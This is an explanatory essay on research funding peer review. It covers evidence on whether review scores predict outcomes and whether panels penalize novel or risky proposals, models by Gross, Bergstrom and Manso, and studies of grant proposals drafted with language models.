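The evidence supports using review scores to separate weak applications from strong ones, although it is less direct than defenders of peer review sometimes imply, because few studies can observe what rejected projects would have achieved. There is much less support for using scores to rank the strong applications. Choosing applications at the 11th percentile over those at the 13th may improve a large agency's results very slightly on average, but so small a difference in score barely helps predict which of two projects will turn out better.

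### What citations miss

Some of the forecasting error may come from using citations to measure what research achieves. Citations are easy to count, but a minority of grants receive most of them. In Li and Agha's data, the median grant had 116 citations while the mean was 291. In the program Gallo and colleagues studied, 30% of the funded grants accounted for 89% of the citation impact. Whether a project becomes highly cited depends partly on events no reviewer could have foreseen, such as a key researcher leaving or another laboratory publishing first.

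Citation counts can also be a poor measure of a study's value. Lindner and Nakamura argue that scientists often cite papers to persuade readers, and that they cite striking positive results more often than equally relevant null results. Some papers with more than 1,000 citations have reported findings that other researchers could not reproduce. A panel might choose very well in funding a careful study that shows a popular treatment does not work, yet get little credit for it when judged by citations.

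A larger grant can also pay for more experiments, which can lead to more papers and more citations. Li and Agha studied only funded grants, so they were not comparing projects that received money with projects that did not, but their main adjustments did not include the size of the award. If better scores brought larger budgets across NIH, as Lauer and colleagues found at the heart institute, the extra money may account for part of the 15% difference in citations.

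Counting citations over a short period is a particular problem for novel research. Papers from the last grants in Li and Agha's sample had at most five years to collect citations. Jian Wang, Reinhilde Veugelers and Paula Stephan reported in 2017 that highly novel papers were more likely than others to reach the most-cited 1% in the long run, but less likely to be among the top papers in their first few years. A short study could therefore record an eventual breakthrough as a mediocre result. If reviewers also undervalue unfamiliar work, their scores will match early citations better than lasting importance, and the study will overstate how well the scores predict which research proves important.

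Li and Agha saw their results for the most-cited papers as evidence against the complaint that panels fail to reward risky projects with great potential. The panels gave their best scores to many of the grants that later produced such papers. But an unusual proposal that a panel placed at the 40th percentile would rarely have received funding, so it would rarely have appeared in the data.

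## Whether reviewers mark down new and risky work

We can learn little from funded grants about how panels treat the unusual proposals they reject. Researchers who help run a funding competition see every score, including those of rejected proposals, and can decide which reviewers assess which proposals. Two teams with some members in common did this at American medical schools.

### Experiments in real competitions

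*Looking Across and Looking Beyond the Knowledge Frontier* (Boudreau, Guinan and colleagues, 2016) describes a competition for ideas about endocrine disease that drew 150 short proposals. Each of 142 medical researchers was randomly assigned 15 proposals and rated their likely impact from 1 to 10. They worked alone and did not know who had written the proposals.

The team first measured intellectual distance, or how far a proposal was from the evaluator's own expertise. A librarian tagged the proposals with the standard subject headings used for medical papers, and the team compared these with the headings on each evaluator's papers. Specialists gave lower scores. Scores for the same proposal rose by about 0.9 points from the closest evaluators to the most distant. Because evaluators were assigned at random, distance itself must have caused the difference. If reviewers had favored their own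 specialty, specialists would have given higher scores. Boudreau and colleagues think that specialists notice more faults. Boudreau (2026), in *Field Experiments in the Science of Science*, reviews 52 published experiments on peer review and concludes that evaluations depend mainly on who the reviewers are and what they know.

The team used the same subject headings to measure novelty. For each proposal, they listed every pair of headings and calculated the share that had never appeared together in the medical literature. For example, a proposal with the headings thyroid disease, sleep and gut bacteria has three pairs. If only sleep and gut bacteria have never appeared together, a third of the pairs are new.

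More novel proposals received lower scores overall, but the drop came mainly in the most novel fifth. Among the more conventional proposals, scores rose with novelty, so these evaluators seem to have wanted something new, up to a point. A straight line fitted to the scores puts the most novel proposal 2.7 points below the least novel, a very large gap on a ten-point scale, but it describes the pattern poorly because it misses that rise.

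The evidence on novelty is weaker than the evidence on distance, because researchers cannot assign novelty to proposals at random. Boudreau and colleagues adjusted for the topic, the author's publication record, and features such as the number of figures and references. They had this information only for proposals from within the university, which left 689 scores. With roughly 14 evaluators per proposal, those scores cover only about 50 proposals, a small sample for estimating a curve.

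In an earlier version of the study, an increase of one standard deviation in novelty lowered a proposal's expected rank by 4.5 percentile points, according to a summary by the Innovation Growth Lab. A drop of that size would not change whether most proposals were funded, but an application that slipped from the 10th percentile to between the 14th and 15th would have missed NIAID's payline of 12. Boudreau, Guinan and colleagues also reported in that version that doubts about feasibility could explain only a minority of the penalty for novelty.

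Members of a real panel also learn each other's scores. *Conservatism Gets Funded?* (Lane, Teplitskiy and colleagues, 2021) tested how this affects them, using two competitions with 369 evaluators and 97 proposals in all. One offered up to $1,000 for computational approaches to health problems, and the other up to $50,000 for research on the body's microbes. Each evaluator first scored a proposal alone. The researchers then presented a made-up range of scores, such as 1 to 3, as coming from other reviewers, and let the evaluator revise the original score.

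Low scores influenced evaluators more than high ones. Compared with evaluators who saw scores close to their own, those who saw lower scores reduced theirs by 0.76 points, while those who saw higher scores raised theirs by 0.45. Evaluators' comments in the second competition may explain this. After seeing lower scores, they mostly wrote about the proposal and often described faults they had missed. After seeing similar or higher scores, they more often wrote that they were confident in their first judgment. In the simulated NIH panel that discussed "Molloy", all three assigned reviewers similarly moved to a worse score after the chair objected.

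Part of the difference may come from the study's design, though. In the first competition, evaluators who had given a 7 or 8 could see only lower scores, and those who had given a 1 or 2 could see only higher ones. When Lane and colleagues kept only evaluators with middling scores, who could have been shown either, lower scores pulled ratings down by 0.63 points and higher scores pulled them up by 0.56, a difference too small to distinguish from chance. Adjusting for the exact starting score widened the gap to 0.66 points down and 0.50 up.

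In 160 cases, the invented scores happened to match the other reviewers' real scores. Evaluators lowered their scores in 25% of these cases and raised them in 9%. Ranking the proposals by the revised scores would have replaced four of the ten winners in one competition and two of the five in the other.

None of this measures risk. Lane and colleagues call a project conservative if it has few weaknesses, and they suggest that sharing scores favors such projects. But a risky project can also have few weaknesses if it is well designed. Their experiment supports the claim that criticism spreads through a panel more easily than praise, but it is only indirect evidence that panels end up with safer projects.

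### Grants that come up for renewal

Azoulay and Greenblatt (2025), in *Does Peer Review Penalize Scientific Risk Taking?*, examined whether NIH's actual decisions penalized risk. They studied 103,164 R01 funding periods between 1980 and 2015, about 45% of which led to a renewal.

Since scientists do not agree on how to measure risk, Azoulay and Greenblatt used four measures, all based on the papers a grant had produced. The table shows how many percentage points the renewal rates for the safest and riskiest tenths of grants differ from the rate for grants in between.

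| Measure | What counts as risky | Safest tenth | Riskiest tenth | Total gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Extreme outcomes | A wide difference in citations between the grant's most and least cited papers | +5.1 | −4.4 | 9.5 |
| Disruption | A paper that later researchers cite without also citing the work it built on | +8.9 | −2.2 | 11.1 |
| Pivoting | Combinations of topics that are new to the scientist | +4.1 | −2.8 | 6.9 |
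| Standing out | Combinations of topics that nobody else funded through the same panel and institute that year had proposed | +2.7 | −1.3 | 4.0 |

These figures are adjusted for the scientist's age, citations and past funding, and for the institution and the panel. A gap of 11.1 points is large when fewer than half of all grants win renewal. The most disruptive tenth had a renewal rate about a fifth lower than the least disruptive tenth.

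On all four measures, the gap comes more from the safest grants doing well than from the riskiest doing badly. This is most true for disruption, where the safest tenth accounts for four-fifths of the gap. The most disruptive grants even did better than somewhat less disruptive ones. Saying that NIH rewards safe work would describe these results at least as well as saying that it punishes risky work.

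On most measures, the penalty was larger for new investigators, those in the first cycle of their first R01. It was smaller for members of the National Academy of Sciences, although there were too few of them for a precise estimate. Pivoting lowered the chance of renewal by about as much even when the original application had proposed the new direction and an earlier panel had approved it.

The study's main weakness is that it infers risk from results. A grant that led to one celebrated paper and one that nobody cited looks risky, but the scientist may have planned two safe projects and carried one out badly. Reviewers at renewal can see the papers, so they may be responding to disappointing work rather than a bold choice. Azoulay and Greenblatt acknowledge that a risky failure and a poor idea can look the same afterwards, and they describe their results as associations, not as proof that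 risk causes rejection. They also had to leave out grants that led to no papers, probably including some of the riskiest. Some scientists without a renewal never applied for one, though judging by the number of successful applications, most probably did.

Azoulay and Greenblatt's data also include only grants that NIH had already funded once. They argue that the true penalty is probably larger, because the first panel may have turned away the boldest applicants. This is plausible, but confirming it would require data on the rejected applications. In *Scientific risk-taking and grant funding*, Azoulay (2023) had proposed using NIH's application records to look for a penalty at the first award.

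The European Research Council, which aims to fund high-risk research, does have data on the applicants it rejected. Early-career scientists with a history of highly novel papers were less likely than others to win its grants. Some of those rejected did less novel work afterwards, perhaps because they had learned that taking risks hurt their chances of funding. This evidence uses novelty as a stand-in for risk and concerns the applicants' earlier papers, not the projects they proposed.

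### Projects that divide reviewers

Individual scientists may be less cautious than the agencies that rely on their scores. Carson, Graff Zivin and Shrader (2023), in *Choose Your Moments*, asked a large sample of biomedical researchers to choose between projects with different sets of reviewer scores. An agency that goes by the average would treat a project scored 3, 3 and 3 the same as one scored 1, 3 and 5. The researchers tended to prefer projects on which reviewers disagreed. According to *Choose Your Moments*, accounting for this preference would change the decision for about 10% of projects, those near the funding line.

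Carson and colleagues say that novel ideas typically divide reviewers and are less likely to earn consistently high ratings. But in the endocrine competition, Boudreau and colleagues found that scores for the most novel proposals were lower but no more spread out than scores for the others. If that holds more generally, a funder that seeks out divisive projects will not necessarily find the novel ones, because reviewers disagree about ordinary proposals too. Favoring a divisive project in a questionnaire is also easier than defending one to a panel that can fund only one application in eight.

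Many scientists believe that funders hold them back. Azoulay and Greenblatt cite a survey of researchers supported by Fast Grants, a private program, in which 78% said they would change their research significantly if funding agencies' demands did not constrain them. The changes they had in mind included more ambitious programs, new topics, and hypotheses that others thought unlikely to succeed. These scientists had sought money from an alternative funder, so they may be more frustrated than most. But if this belief keeps applicants from submitting their boldest ideas, even a fair panel will fund mostly safe work.

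### Why other studies find that novelty helps

Several studies seem to contradict this. Misha Teplitskiy and others reported in 2022 that editors at 49 journals were more likely to accept novel manuscripts than conventional ones. In the NIH renewal data, Azoulay and Greenblatt found that novelty raised the chance of renewal by about as much as risk lowered it. Mikko Packalen and Jay Bhattacharya, whose work Stephan and Franzoni (2023) describe, found that NIH gave less support to research based on the newest or the oldest ideas than to research based on ideas in between.

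Some of the conflict disappears when novelty and risk are considered separately. Barry Marshall and Robin Warren's idea that a bacterium causes stomach ulcers was highly novel because it contradicted decades of medical opinion. But it was fairly straightforward to test, since they could look for the bacterium in patients. A panel might welcome a project like that and still avoid one whose experiments might not work at all. In the renewal data, controlling for novelty hardly changed the penalty for risk.

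Researchers also define novelty differently. Boudreau and colleagues counted pairs of topics that had never appeared together before. Azoulay and Greenblatt counted pairs that had first appeared together within the previous three years, which would include topics in a new field that many laboratories were rushing into. Reviewers could reward fashionable topics while marking down ideas without precedent. This can't be the whole explanation, since Azoulay and Greenblatt got a similar result when they counted only pairs from the past year. But projects that scored higher on their "standing out" measure, which is closer to what most people mean by unconventional, were renewed less often.

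The amount of novelty also matters. In the endocrine competition, evaluators rewarded novelty among the less novel proposals but penalized it among the more novel ones, so a researcher who looked at only one group would have misjudged the overall relationship. The peak that Packalen and Bhattacharya found fits this pattern, although they measured the age of ideas rather than new combinations.

The journal results also differ because referees judge finished work and rarely see projects that failed, so the journals were choosing mostly among projects that had worked. A scientist could therefore have trouble funding a novel project but little trouble publishing it once it had worked. Grant renewals fall between new applications and journal submissions, since the applicant has already persuaded one panel and has papers to show the next. In 2015, NIH funded 34.5% of applications to renew an R01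 or similar grant and 16.1% of applications for new ones.

The use of AI writing tools offers some indirect evidence about first awards. Northwestern University's *Chatbots are changing who wins research grants study finds* (2026) reports that proposals with more signs of AI assistance resembled recently funded work more closely, and that NIH was more likely to fund them. The funded projects led to more papers but not to more highly cited ones. NIH panels may have preferred the familiar ideas, but AI may also have made the proposals clearer, which could explain their success. Kellogg Insight's *AI Could Help Researchers Get Funding* reports that the pattern did not appear at the National Science Foundation, even for biomedical research. It may therefore depend on something particular to NIH, such as its emphasis on preliminary results.

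### Whether the penalty is a mistake

A penalty for risk might be justified, because scientists can be overconfident about their own projects and a funder that approved every very risky project would pay for many failures from which nobody learned anything. Azoulay and Greenblatt take this possibility seriously but offer two pieces of evidence that NIH penalizes risk too heavily.

The penalty for risky work was larger for new investigators and tended to be larger in novel areas of research. Azoulay and Greenblatt reason that a sensible funder would be more tolerant of risk in these cases, because a risky project can teach reviewers more when they know little about the scientist or the field. The result for novel areas is less consistent. It was clear for pivoting and standing out, but for extreme outcomes and disruption Azoulay and Greenblatt could not distinguish the penalty in highly novel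 areas from the penalty elsewhere.

The treatment of new investigators also has a more innocent explanation. A reviewer who has followed a scientist for twenty years will not change her opinion much because of one paper that nobody cited. If the scientist is unknown to her, that paper may be much of her evidence. She could be using the evidence correctly and still penalize the newcomer more. This would be fair as a judgment of ability, though it might be bad policy if the funder wants newcomers to explore.

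Azoulay and Greenblatt also applied a test that the economist Gary Becker developed for discrimination. If an employer hires workers from one group only when they are unusually good, those workers should outperform their colleagues. Likewise, if NIH holds risky projects to a higher standard, the risky projects it renews should do better than the safe ones. Patents cited papers from the riskier renewed grants more often, on all four measures. For extreme outcomes, the relationship reversed after they adjusted for how productive the grant had been in its first cycle.

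A well-known weakness of this test is that it compares averages, which can mislead, instead of comparing projects that only just passed. Suppose a panel can tell what each project is worth and renews every project worth at least 5 points. The safe projects are spread evenly between 4 and 6 points, and the risky ones between 0 and 10. The renewed safe projects will average 5.5 points and the renewed risky ones 7.5, even though the panel held both to the same standard. Patents also measure only one kind of benefit, and a project can advance basic biology without leading to a patent.

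So the evidence that NIH renews risky grants less often is stronger than the evidence that it should renew more of them. The endocrine competition likewise leaves open whether reviewers were wrong to mark down novel proposals. Boudreau and colleagues suspect that experts misjudge ideas outside their field's established ways of thinking. But they did not observe what the proposals would have achieved, and they accept that the most novel ones may have had poorer prospects on average.

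## Why review in advance discourages risky proposals

In 2021, Gross and Bergstrom used a mathematical model to show that funding can be cautious even when reviewers are neither timid nor biased against ideas unlike their own. The reviewers in the model are honest, reason perfectly and have no dislike of risk, yet they can still turn down experiments whose results would have impressed them.

### What an experiment is worth

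Gross and Bergstrom assume that scientists value an experiment for how much it changes beliefs. The change might be the overthrow of a theory or just greater confidence in it, but an experiment that leaves everyone thinking what they thought before is worth nothing. Since nobody knows the result in advance, the expected value is an average over the possible outcomes:

value of an experiment = sum over outcomes of (probability of the outcome × value of the shift in beliefs it causes)

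The answer depends on whose probabilities go into the formula and whose beliefs the experiment is supposed to shift. A scientist who wants to publish uses her own probabilities to predict the result. But she has to interest her peers, who will referee the paper, so she counts the shift in their beliefs:

value for publishing = sum over outcomes of (scientist's probability × shift in peers' beliefs)

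If she needs a grant first, the reviewers' probabilities replace hers. The reviewers might care about what they would learn themselves or about what their whole field would learn, which gives two versions:

value for a grant, own learning = sum over outcomes of (reviewers' probability × shift in reviewers' own beliefs)

value for a grant, community's learning = sum over outcomes of (reviewers' probability × shift in the community's beliefs)

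In Gross and Bergstrom's experience, funders often don't tell reviewers which version they want. NIH's overall impact score is closer to the community version, because reviewers use it to rate a project's influence on its field.

### Life on Mars

Gross and Bergstrom illustrate the formulas with an experiment that would settle whether there is life on Mars. In their example, 70% of the field is almost certain there is no life, and the other 30% is almost certain there is. People who turn out to be wrong change their minds and value the experiment at 1, while those who turn out to be right learn nothing and value it at 0.

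A scientist who is sure there is no life expects the experiment to find none. That result would change the minds of 30% of her peers, so its value for publishing is 0.3 × 1 + 0.7 × 0, or 0.3. A colleague who is sure there is life expects to change the minds of the other 70%, so for him the value is 0.7. Neither would run the experiment out of curiosity, because both think they know the answer.

Reviewers who care only about their own learning value the experiment at 0, because each expects to be proved right. If they care instead about the community's learning, the 70% who expect no life value it at 0.3 and the 30% who expect life value it at 0.7. The average value is 0.7 × 0.3 + 0.3 × 0.7, or 0.42.

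| Purpose of the experiment | Value if the scientist is sure there is no life | Value if the scientist is sure there is life |
|---|---|---|
| Satisfying her or his own curiosity | 0 | 0 |
| Publishing | 0.3 | 0.7 |
| Winning a grant from reviewers who care about their own learning | 0 | 0 |
| Winning a grant from reviewers who care about the community's learning | 0.42 | 0.42 |

Reviewers give both scientists the same score because the scientists' own beliefs don't enter the calculation. The believer in Martian life does worse than the 0.7 he expected, while the scientist who agrees with the majority does better than her own estimate of 0.3. So compared with what proposers expect, review in advance undervalues projects whose proposers disagree with most of their field.

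The experiment's score of 0 from reviewers who care about their own learning is more surprising. None of them would fund it, even though it would change the minds of at least 30% of the field whatever it found.

### Betting against the prevailing view

Most scientists are less certain than the ones in the Mars example. To handle partial beliefs, Gross and Bergstrom use the Brier score, a standard measure of forecast accuracy. The value of a shift in belief is then the square of the change in probability. Going from 10% to 100% is worth 0.9², or 0.81, while going from 10% to 0% is worth only 0.01.

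Suppose a scientist is 90% sure that a neglected virus causes a certain disease, and all her peers put the chance at 10%. An experiment could settle the question. Its value for publishing is 0.9 × 0.81 + 0.1 × 0.01 = 0.73 by her probabilities, but 0.1 × 0.81 + 0.9 × 0.01 = 0.09 by the reviewers'. She could instead study a question on which everyone, including her, thinks the odds are even. Either answer would move beliefs by 50 percentage points, so the experiment's value is 0.5² = 0.25 by everyone's probabilities. She should choose the virus if she only has to publish, and the even question if she needs a grant.

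The reviewers in this example give full weight to the chance of a big surprise, so they aren't avoiding risk. They just think the chance is small. If the researcher manages to run the experiment and turns out to be right, the same people will value the result at 0.81 when they referee her paper. A researcher who knows something the reviewers do not can benefit from it only after the results are in.

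She could try to explain why she believes in the virus. If she can write down her evidence, reviewers who reason as the model assumes will move towards her view. The remaining gap comes from what she can't convey.

She may also be wrong. If 10% is the better estimate, the experiment will probably confirm what everyone already thought, and the money would have done more good elsewhere. Gross and Bergstrom use their model to describe how review influences scientists' choices, and they do not judge whose beliefs are correct or whether the influence is good. Review in advance will screen out good long shots along with bad ones, and how much good research is lost depends on how often dissenting scientists are right.

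Judging by results does not reward every dissenter either. Few experiments are completely decisive, and peers who are nearly certain will dismiss a surprising result as a fluke. According to Gross and Bergstrom, the best question for a scientist who wants to publish is one where she is convinced of the answer and her peers are mostly but not fully convinced of the opposite.

Because scientists usually share their views with others, Gross and Bergstrom also simulated a community divided into a majority and a minority camp on each question. Each of 50 simulated scientists chose the most promising of 15 questions. Scientists who wanted to publish mostly chose questions on which the community disagreed and leaned against the claim the scientist favored. Those who wanted grants chose questions on which opinion was evenly balanced overall. If reviewers cared about what they themselves would learn,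 the scientists chose questions on which nearly everyone was unsure. If reviewers cared about what the community would learn, they chose controversies between two camps, as long as neither camp was too certain to be persuaded.

Suppose half the community thinks a claim has a 10% chance of being true and the other half thinks it has a 90% chance. We can measure the value of a decisive experiment by the average squared change in belief it is expected to produce. Each reviewer expects to learn little, so the experiment's value for their own learning is 0.09. But either result would greatly surprise half the community, so its value for the community's learning is 0.41. If everyone had started at 50%, both values would be 0.25. Gross and Bergstrom prove that, for any decisive experiment and a given average belief, disagreement makes a proposal less attractive to reviewers who care about their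 own learning and more attractive to those who care about the community's.

This gives funders a reason to hold panel meetings even if discussion does not make scores more reliable. When reviewers hear their colleagues disagree, they learn that the field is divided and can then recognize a proposal that would settle the dispute.

### Where the argument can fail

Gross and Bergstrom assume in their model that scientists are Bayesians, who revise their beliefs exactly as much as the evidence warrants under the rules of probability. Real scientists sometimes defend their positions instead, and Gross and Bergstrom accept that reviewers in a heated controversy may favor results that support their own side. If referees reject the virus study because they dislike its conclusion, being right will not help its author, and ex post review loses much of its advantage for unpopular ideas.

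The model also assumes that everyone agrees on what each result would mean. If the scientist's peers distrust her method for detecting the virus, a positive result may barely change their minds. She would then have to convince them that the method is sound before she could benefit from what she knows.

Comparing questions works best when they are about equally important. Gross and Bergstrom note that a credible antiviral drug for COVID-19 may be well worth testing even if everyone thinks it will probably fail. But importance does not make every treatment worth testing, and they also note that scientists declined to test some of the more outlandish COVID-19 treatments that politicians promoted.

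Finally, each scientist in the model makes one choice and does not compete with others for a limited number of grants. In a real career, a scientist whose hunches keep proving right builds a reputation, and reviewers may start to trust her probabilities over their own. That could be one reason Azoulay and Greenblatt found a smaller penalty for risky work among members of the National Academy of Sciences.

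### When nobody can see how hard a scientist worked

Many risky projects do not contradict anyone's beliefs. Everyone might agree that a new kind of microscope would be valuable but may never work. In *Rationalizing risk aversion in science*, Gross and Bergstrom (2024) argue that rewarding scientists for their results discourages them from taking on projects that might produce nothing worth publishing.

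In this later model, each scientist decides how hard to work and how risky a project to attempt. Riskier projects fail more often but are worth more when they succeed. The rest of the scientific community, which hands out jobs and prestige, sees only the results. When a project yields nothing, the community can't tell whether the scientist attempted a risky project or did little work.

If the scientific community rewarded failure as generously as success, nobody would have a reason to work hard. It therefore rewards publication, which favors safe projects because they are more likely to be published. The community could offset this by rewarding major discoveries far more than minor ones, but a hardworking scientist who was unlucky would then have little to live on, and scientists dislike risking their livelihoods. Because they largely set their own rewards, they settle for a compromise that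 protects them better but encourages less risk-taking than the fastest progress would require.

Gross and Bergstrom give a numerical example in which r is the chance that a project fails despite full effort, and successful projects are worth r on average. Averaged over successes and failures, a project is worth r × (1 − r). If r is 0.2, projects usually succeed but are worth only 0.16 on average. If r is 0.5, half of all projects fail, but the average value reaches its maximum of 0.25. If scientists chose their own rewards, they would take less risk and work less hard, and the average value would fall to about 0.203, 19% below the maximum.

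If the community could observe how hard researchers worked, it could pay everyone who worked hard enough the same amount whether or not their projects succeeded. Researchers would then have no reason to play safe, even if the community could not observe how risky their projects were.

Gross and Bergstrom proved that scientists take too little risk in the special case where effort affects only the chance of getting a publishable result. A second numerical example, in which effort also makes the results more valuable, showed the same pattern. They expect the pattern to hold widely but could not prove that it does. The model treats all scientists alike and gives each a single project. Real scientists can run a safe project alongside a risky one or salvage something useful from a failure, and either would make risk easier to bear.

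Judging by results encourages risk in the 2021 model and discourages it in the 2024 one because the models concern different risks. It encourages scientists to bet on claims that others doubt, but discourages them from projects that may produce nothing. Grant applicants can be discouraged from both kinds of risk, because reviewers discount unpopular ideas in advance and, when scientists apply again, ask what the last grant produced. Gross and Bergstrom think that funders who require past productivity work against their own programs for risky research, though the requirement may be a reasonable compromise when only results are visible.

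### How applicants adapt

*The Costs of Competition in Distributing Scarce Research Funds*, a 2024 review, notes that researchers might adjust their proposals to a bias they perceive, even if that bias isn't real. If they hold back their boldest ideas, rejection rates will understate the effect of review in advance.

The best-known evidence is the Fast Grants survey. Patrick Collison, Tyler Cowen and Patrick Hsu started the program in April 2020 to pay for COVID-19 research. Applicants could fill in the form in less than half an hour, and the first grants went out within 48 hours. The program looked for projects that at least one or two reviewers strongly supported, and did not require reviewers to agree. The founders' *What we learned doing Fast Grants* (a16z, 2021) reports the recipients' answers, including the 78% who said they would change their research "a lot".

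A changed research program need not be a riskier one, so the 78% figure does not by itself show that funders suppress risky research, though it is often used as evidence of this. The founders also reported that 81% would become more ambitious and 62% would work outside their usual field, which is closer to novelty than to risk. The answer that best matches the 2021 model is that 44% would pursue more hypotheses that others consider unlikely, a large minority but far below 78%.

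The survey recorded what scientists thought they would do, not what they did, and the essay does not give the number of respondents. The writer Nadia Asparouhova quotes the question as offering "unconstrained, permanent funding", wording that may have appealed to some respondents because they would never have to apply for a grant again. According to a16z, 57% of respondents spent more than a quarter of their time on applications.

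More secure funding does not seem to make everyone bolder. *Money, Time, and Grant Design* (2023) found that longer grants had no clear average effect on researchers' willingness to take risks. But when a grant became 2.7 times as long, the effect was about ten percentage points larger for tenured professors than for those without tenure. The 2024 model would predict this, since a tenured professor has less to lose from a failed project.

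Applicants can also make a doubtful idea more acceptable by collecting preliminary data. In the example of the neglected virus, early results that raised the reviewers' estimate from 10% to 50% would raise the value of the full experiment from 0.09 to 0.25. Results that raised the estimate to 90% would return the value to 0.09, because the reviewers would already be fairly sure of the answer. Real panels probably don't penalize strong preliminary data like this, since they also want to know whether the project will work.

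But someone has to pay for the early results. *AI exposes what grant review really measures* (Trattner and LaRosa, 2026) compares two proposals to study AI-driven news systems. One concerns a language that few people speak, which has no established dataset or agreed measure of success. The other concerns a widely used English-language system, and its applicants already have data and preliminary results. A panel could reasonably judge the English project more feasible. But if panels keep making that choice, the smaller language will remain poorly studied because it lacks earlier research.

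Some scientists reportedly get around the problem by applying with their "boring" ideas and spending part of the money on experimental ones. Asparouhova attributes this observation to Alexey Guzey, who investigated the life sciences in 2019. The evidence is anecdotal, but if the practice is common, scientists' proposals will look more cautious than their research.

Caution could also spread without any researcher deliberately becoming more cautious. *The Natural Selection of Conservative Science* (2019) uses simulations to study which research strategies survive. If risky projects are hard to fund and publish, laboratories that attempt them earn less credit, and cautious laboratories may replace those laboratories. In the simulations, selection was more likely to favor risk-taking when successful risky work brought larger rewards.

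### Proposals drafted with language models

Language models could make it easier to write the kind of proposal that panels already like. *When Excellence Stops Producing Knowledge* (2026), an opinion paper, suggests that these models may push proposals towards approaches that people have already written about. *Winning Reviews, Losing Discovery* (2026) argues more generally that automation lets researchers adapt faster to whatever evaluators reward.

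*The Rise of Large Language Models* (Qian, Wen and colleagues, 2026), the Northwestern University study, found that AI-assisted proposals were more similar to recently funded work. The team had about 5,700 confidential proposals from two large universities, including rejected ones, and about 131,000 public awards from NIH and NSF.

The researchers estimated how much a language model had contributed to each abstract by comparing the abstract's vocabulary with that of abstracts from 2021 and of versions that a model had rewritten. They then used software that represents the meaning of a text as a list of numbers to measure how far each abstract was from everything the same agency had funded the year before. They ranked the abstracts by this distance, with the most unusual first.

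Going from low to high use of language models (the 25th to the 75th percentile) was associated with a drop in this ranking of about five percentile points among NSF awards and about four among NIH awards. These shifts are modest, roughly from the middle of the ranking to the 45th or 46th percentile. The confidential proposals showed the same tendency. The team compared each scientist's proposals and awards only with that scientist's other ones, so lasting differences in boldness between scientists can't explain the result.

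Qian and colleagues tested whether language models only make different ideas sound alike by measuring the 2021 abstracts again after a model had rewritten them. The abstracts' average distance from funded work hardly changed, which suggests that the AI-assisted proposals differed in substance and not just in style.

This does not show that the models steered scientists towards familiar ideas. The data would look the same if scientists wrote their unusual proposals themselves and let a model draft the routine ones. Qian and colleagues acknowledge this and call their results correlations. They also found that proposals with more AI involvement were no further from the scientist's own earlier proposals, so there was no sign of scientists abandoning their usual topics to follow the agencies.

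Detecting AI use from vocabulary may also become less reliable. Naser (2026), in *LLM Signals in Funded Grants*, counted words and phrases typical of language models in 221,425 funded abstracts from NSF, NIH and UK Research and Innovation, the main British public funder. Their frequency rose by 27% to 54% after the release of ChatGPT. By 2026 it had fallen well below its peak at NSF and the British funder, but it was still rising at NIH. Naser points out that newer models may use fewer of these words and that writers who know about them may remove them, so the fall does not necessarily mean that scientists were using AI less.

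## What judging by results encourages and distorts

In 1980, the geneticist Mario Capecchi asked NIH for money for three projects. Reviewers liked the two that built on his earlier work. The third was to alter a chosen gene in mammalian cells, and they thought the new DNA was very unlikely ever to find its matching sequence. NIH funded the grant but advised him to drop the third project. Capecchi put almost all his effort into it anyway. By 1984 he had strong evidence that the method worked, and the reviewers began their critique of his renewal application with "We are glad that you didn't follow our advice." He shared a Nobel Prize in 2007.

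*NIH Peer Review* (Azoulay, Graff Zivin and Manso, 2012) recounts Capecchi's work on gene targeting, which illustrates the argument for waiting for results before judging. In 1984 the reviewers could see evidence that gene targeting was feasible, so they didn't have to guess. Until then, Capecchi could act on a belief that his reviewers did not share. But he could do so only because NIH had already given him money for other work, and he later wrote that failure would have abruptly ended his NIH funding. Scientists who took similar gambles and lost are harder to find, so one success is weak evidence of how often such gambles succeed.

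### Why exploration needs room for early failure

Judging by results can encourage or discourage such gambles, depending on when the judging happens and how harshly the judge treats failure. *Motivating Innovation* (Manso, 2011) models this with an employer and a worker over two periods. In each period, the worker can use a conventional method with a known chance of success, try a new method whose chance is unknown, or shirk. The new method is less likely to succeed at first, but if it succeeds in the first period, it is more likely than the conventional method to succeed in the second. The employer sees whether the worker succeeds but not which method she used.

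Suppose the conventional method succeeds half the time. The new method has an even chance of being good, in which case it succeeds 80% of the time, and an even chance of being useless. A worker who tries it first has a 0.5 × 0.8, or 0.4, chance of success. If it succeeds, she uses it again. If it fails, she goes back to the conventional method. Her expected number of successes is

0.4 + (0.4 × 0.8) + (0.6 × 0.5) = 1.02

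A worker who uses the conventional method twice expects 1.00, so exploring is slightly better even though it will probably fail at first.

Suppose the employer fires anyone who fails in the first period. The explorer loses the last term of the sum and expects 0.72 successes. The conventional worker expects 0.5 + (0.5 × 0.5), or 0.75. If the employer pays the same amount for each success and both methods take equal effort, the worker should now choose the conventional method.

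Manso found the cheapest pay scheme that persuades the worker to explore. It pays nothing for a success in the first period, since the conventional method is more likely to produce one. It pays for two successes in a row and for a success after a failure. A worker who fails and then succeeds therefore earns more than one who succeeds and then fails.

The scheme may even pay for an early failure if that is the best evidence that the worker explored. In the example, an explorer is 1.2 times as likely as a conventional worker to fail in the first period (0.6 against 0.5) and 1.28 times as likely to succeed twice (0.32 against 0.25). The employer should therefore reward two successes, though early failure can be the better evidence of exploration when the method is more radical.

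In Gross and Bergstrom's 2024 model, scientists need some protection from failure because they dislike risking their livelihoods. Manso's worker doesn't mind risk, but she still needs the protection because repeating the conventional method may otherwise pay better.

The employer also has to make a credible promise about the second period. With only short-term contracts, persuading the worker to explore costs more and is sometimes impossible, because rewarding early success encourages the conventional method and rewarding early failure encourages shirking. The threat of firing can discourage both exploring and shirking, so a funder that never cut anyone off would not necessarily get more exploration.

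### Howard Hughes investigators and NIH grantees

The Howard Hughes Medical Institute, a private funder of biomedical research, runs a program with several of the features that Manso recommends. It chooses scientists rather than projects and supports them for five years, usually renewing the award at least once. It gives them detailed feedback and encourages them to move money to a new approach when the first one fails. By contrast, Azoulay, Graff Zivin and Manso describe the typical R01 as a three-year grant for a project with defined deliverables, which comes with limited feedback and is hard to renew after a failure.

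*Incentives and Creativity* (2011), by the same three economists, compares scientists under the two systems. Howard Hughes does not choose its investigators at random, so the economists built a comparison group. They started with NIH-funded scientists in the same subfields who had won prestigious early-career prizes, then removed those who did not resemble the Howard Hughes investigators on the factors they knew the institute considered. Before the appointments, the two groups' output of highly cited papers had followed parallel trends.

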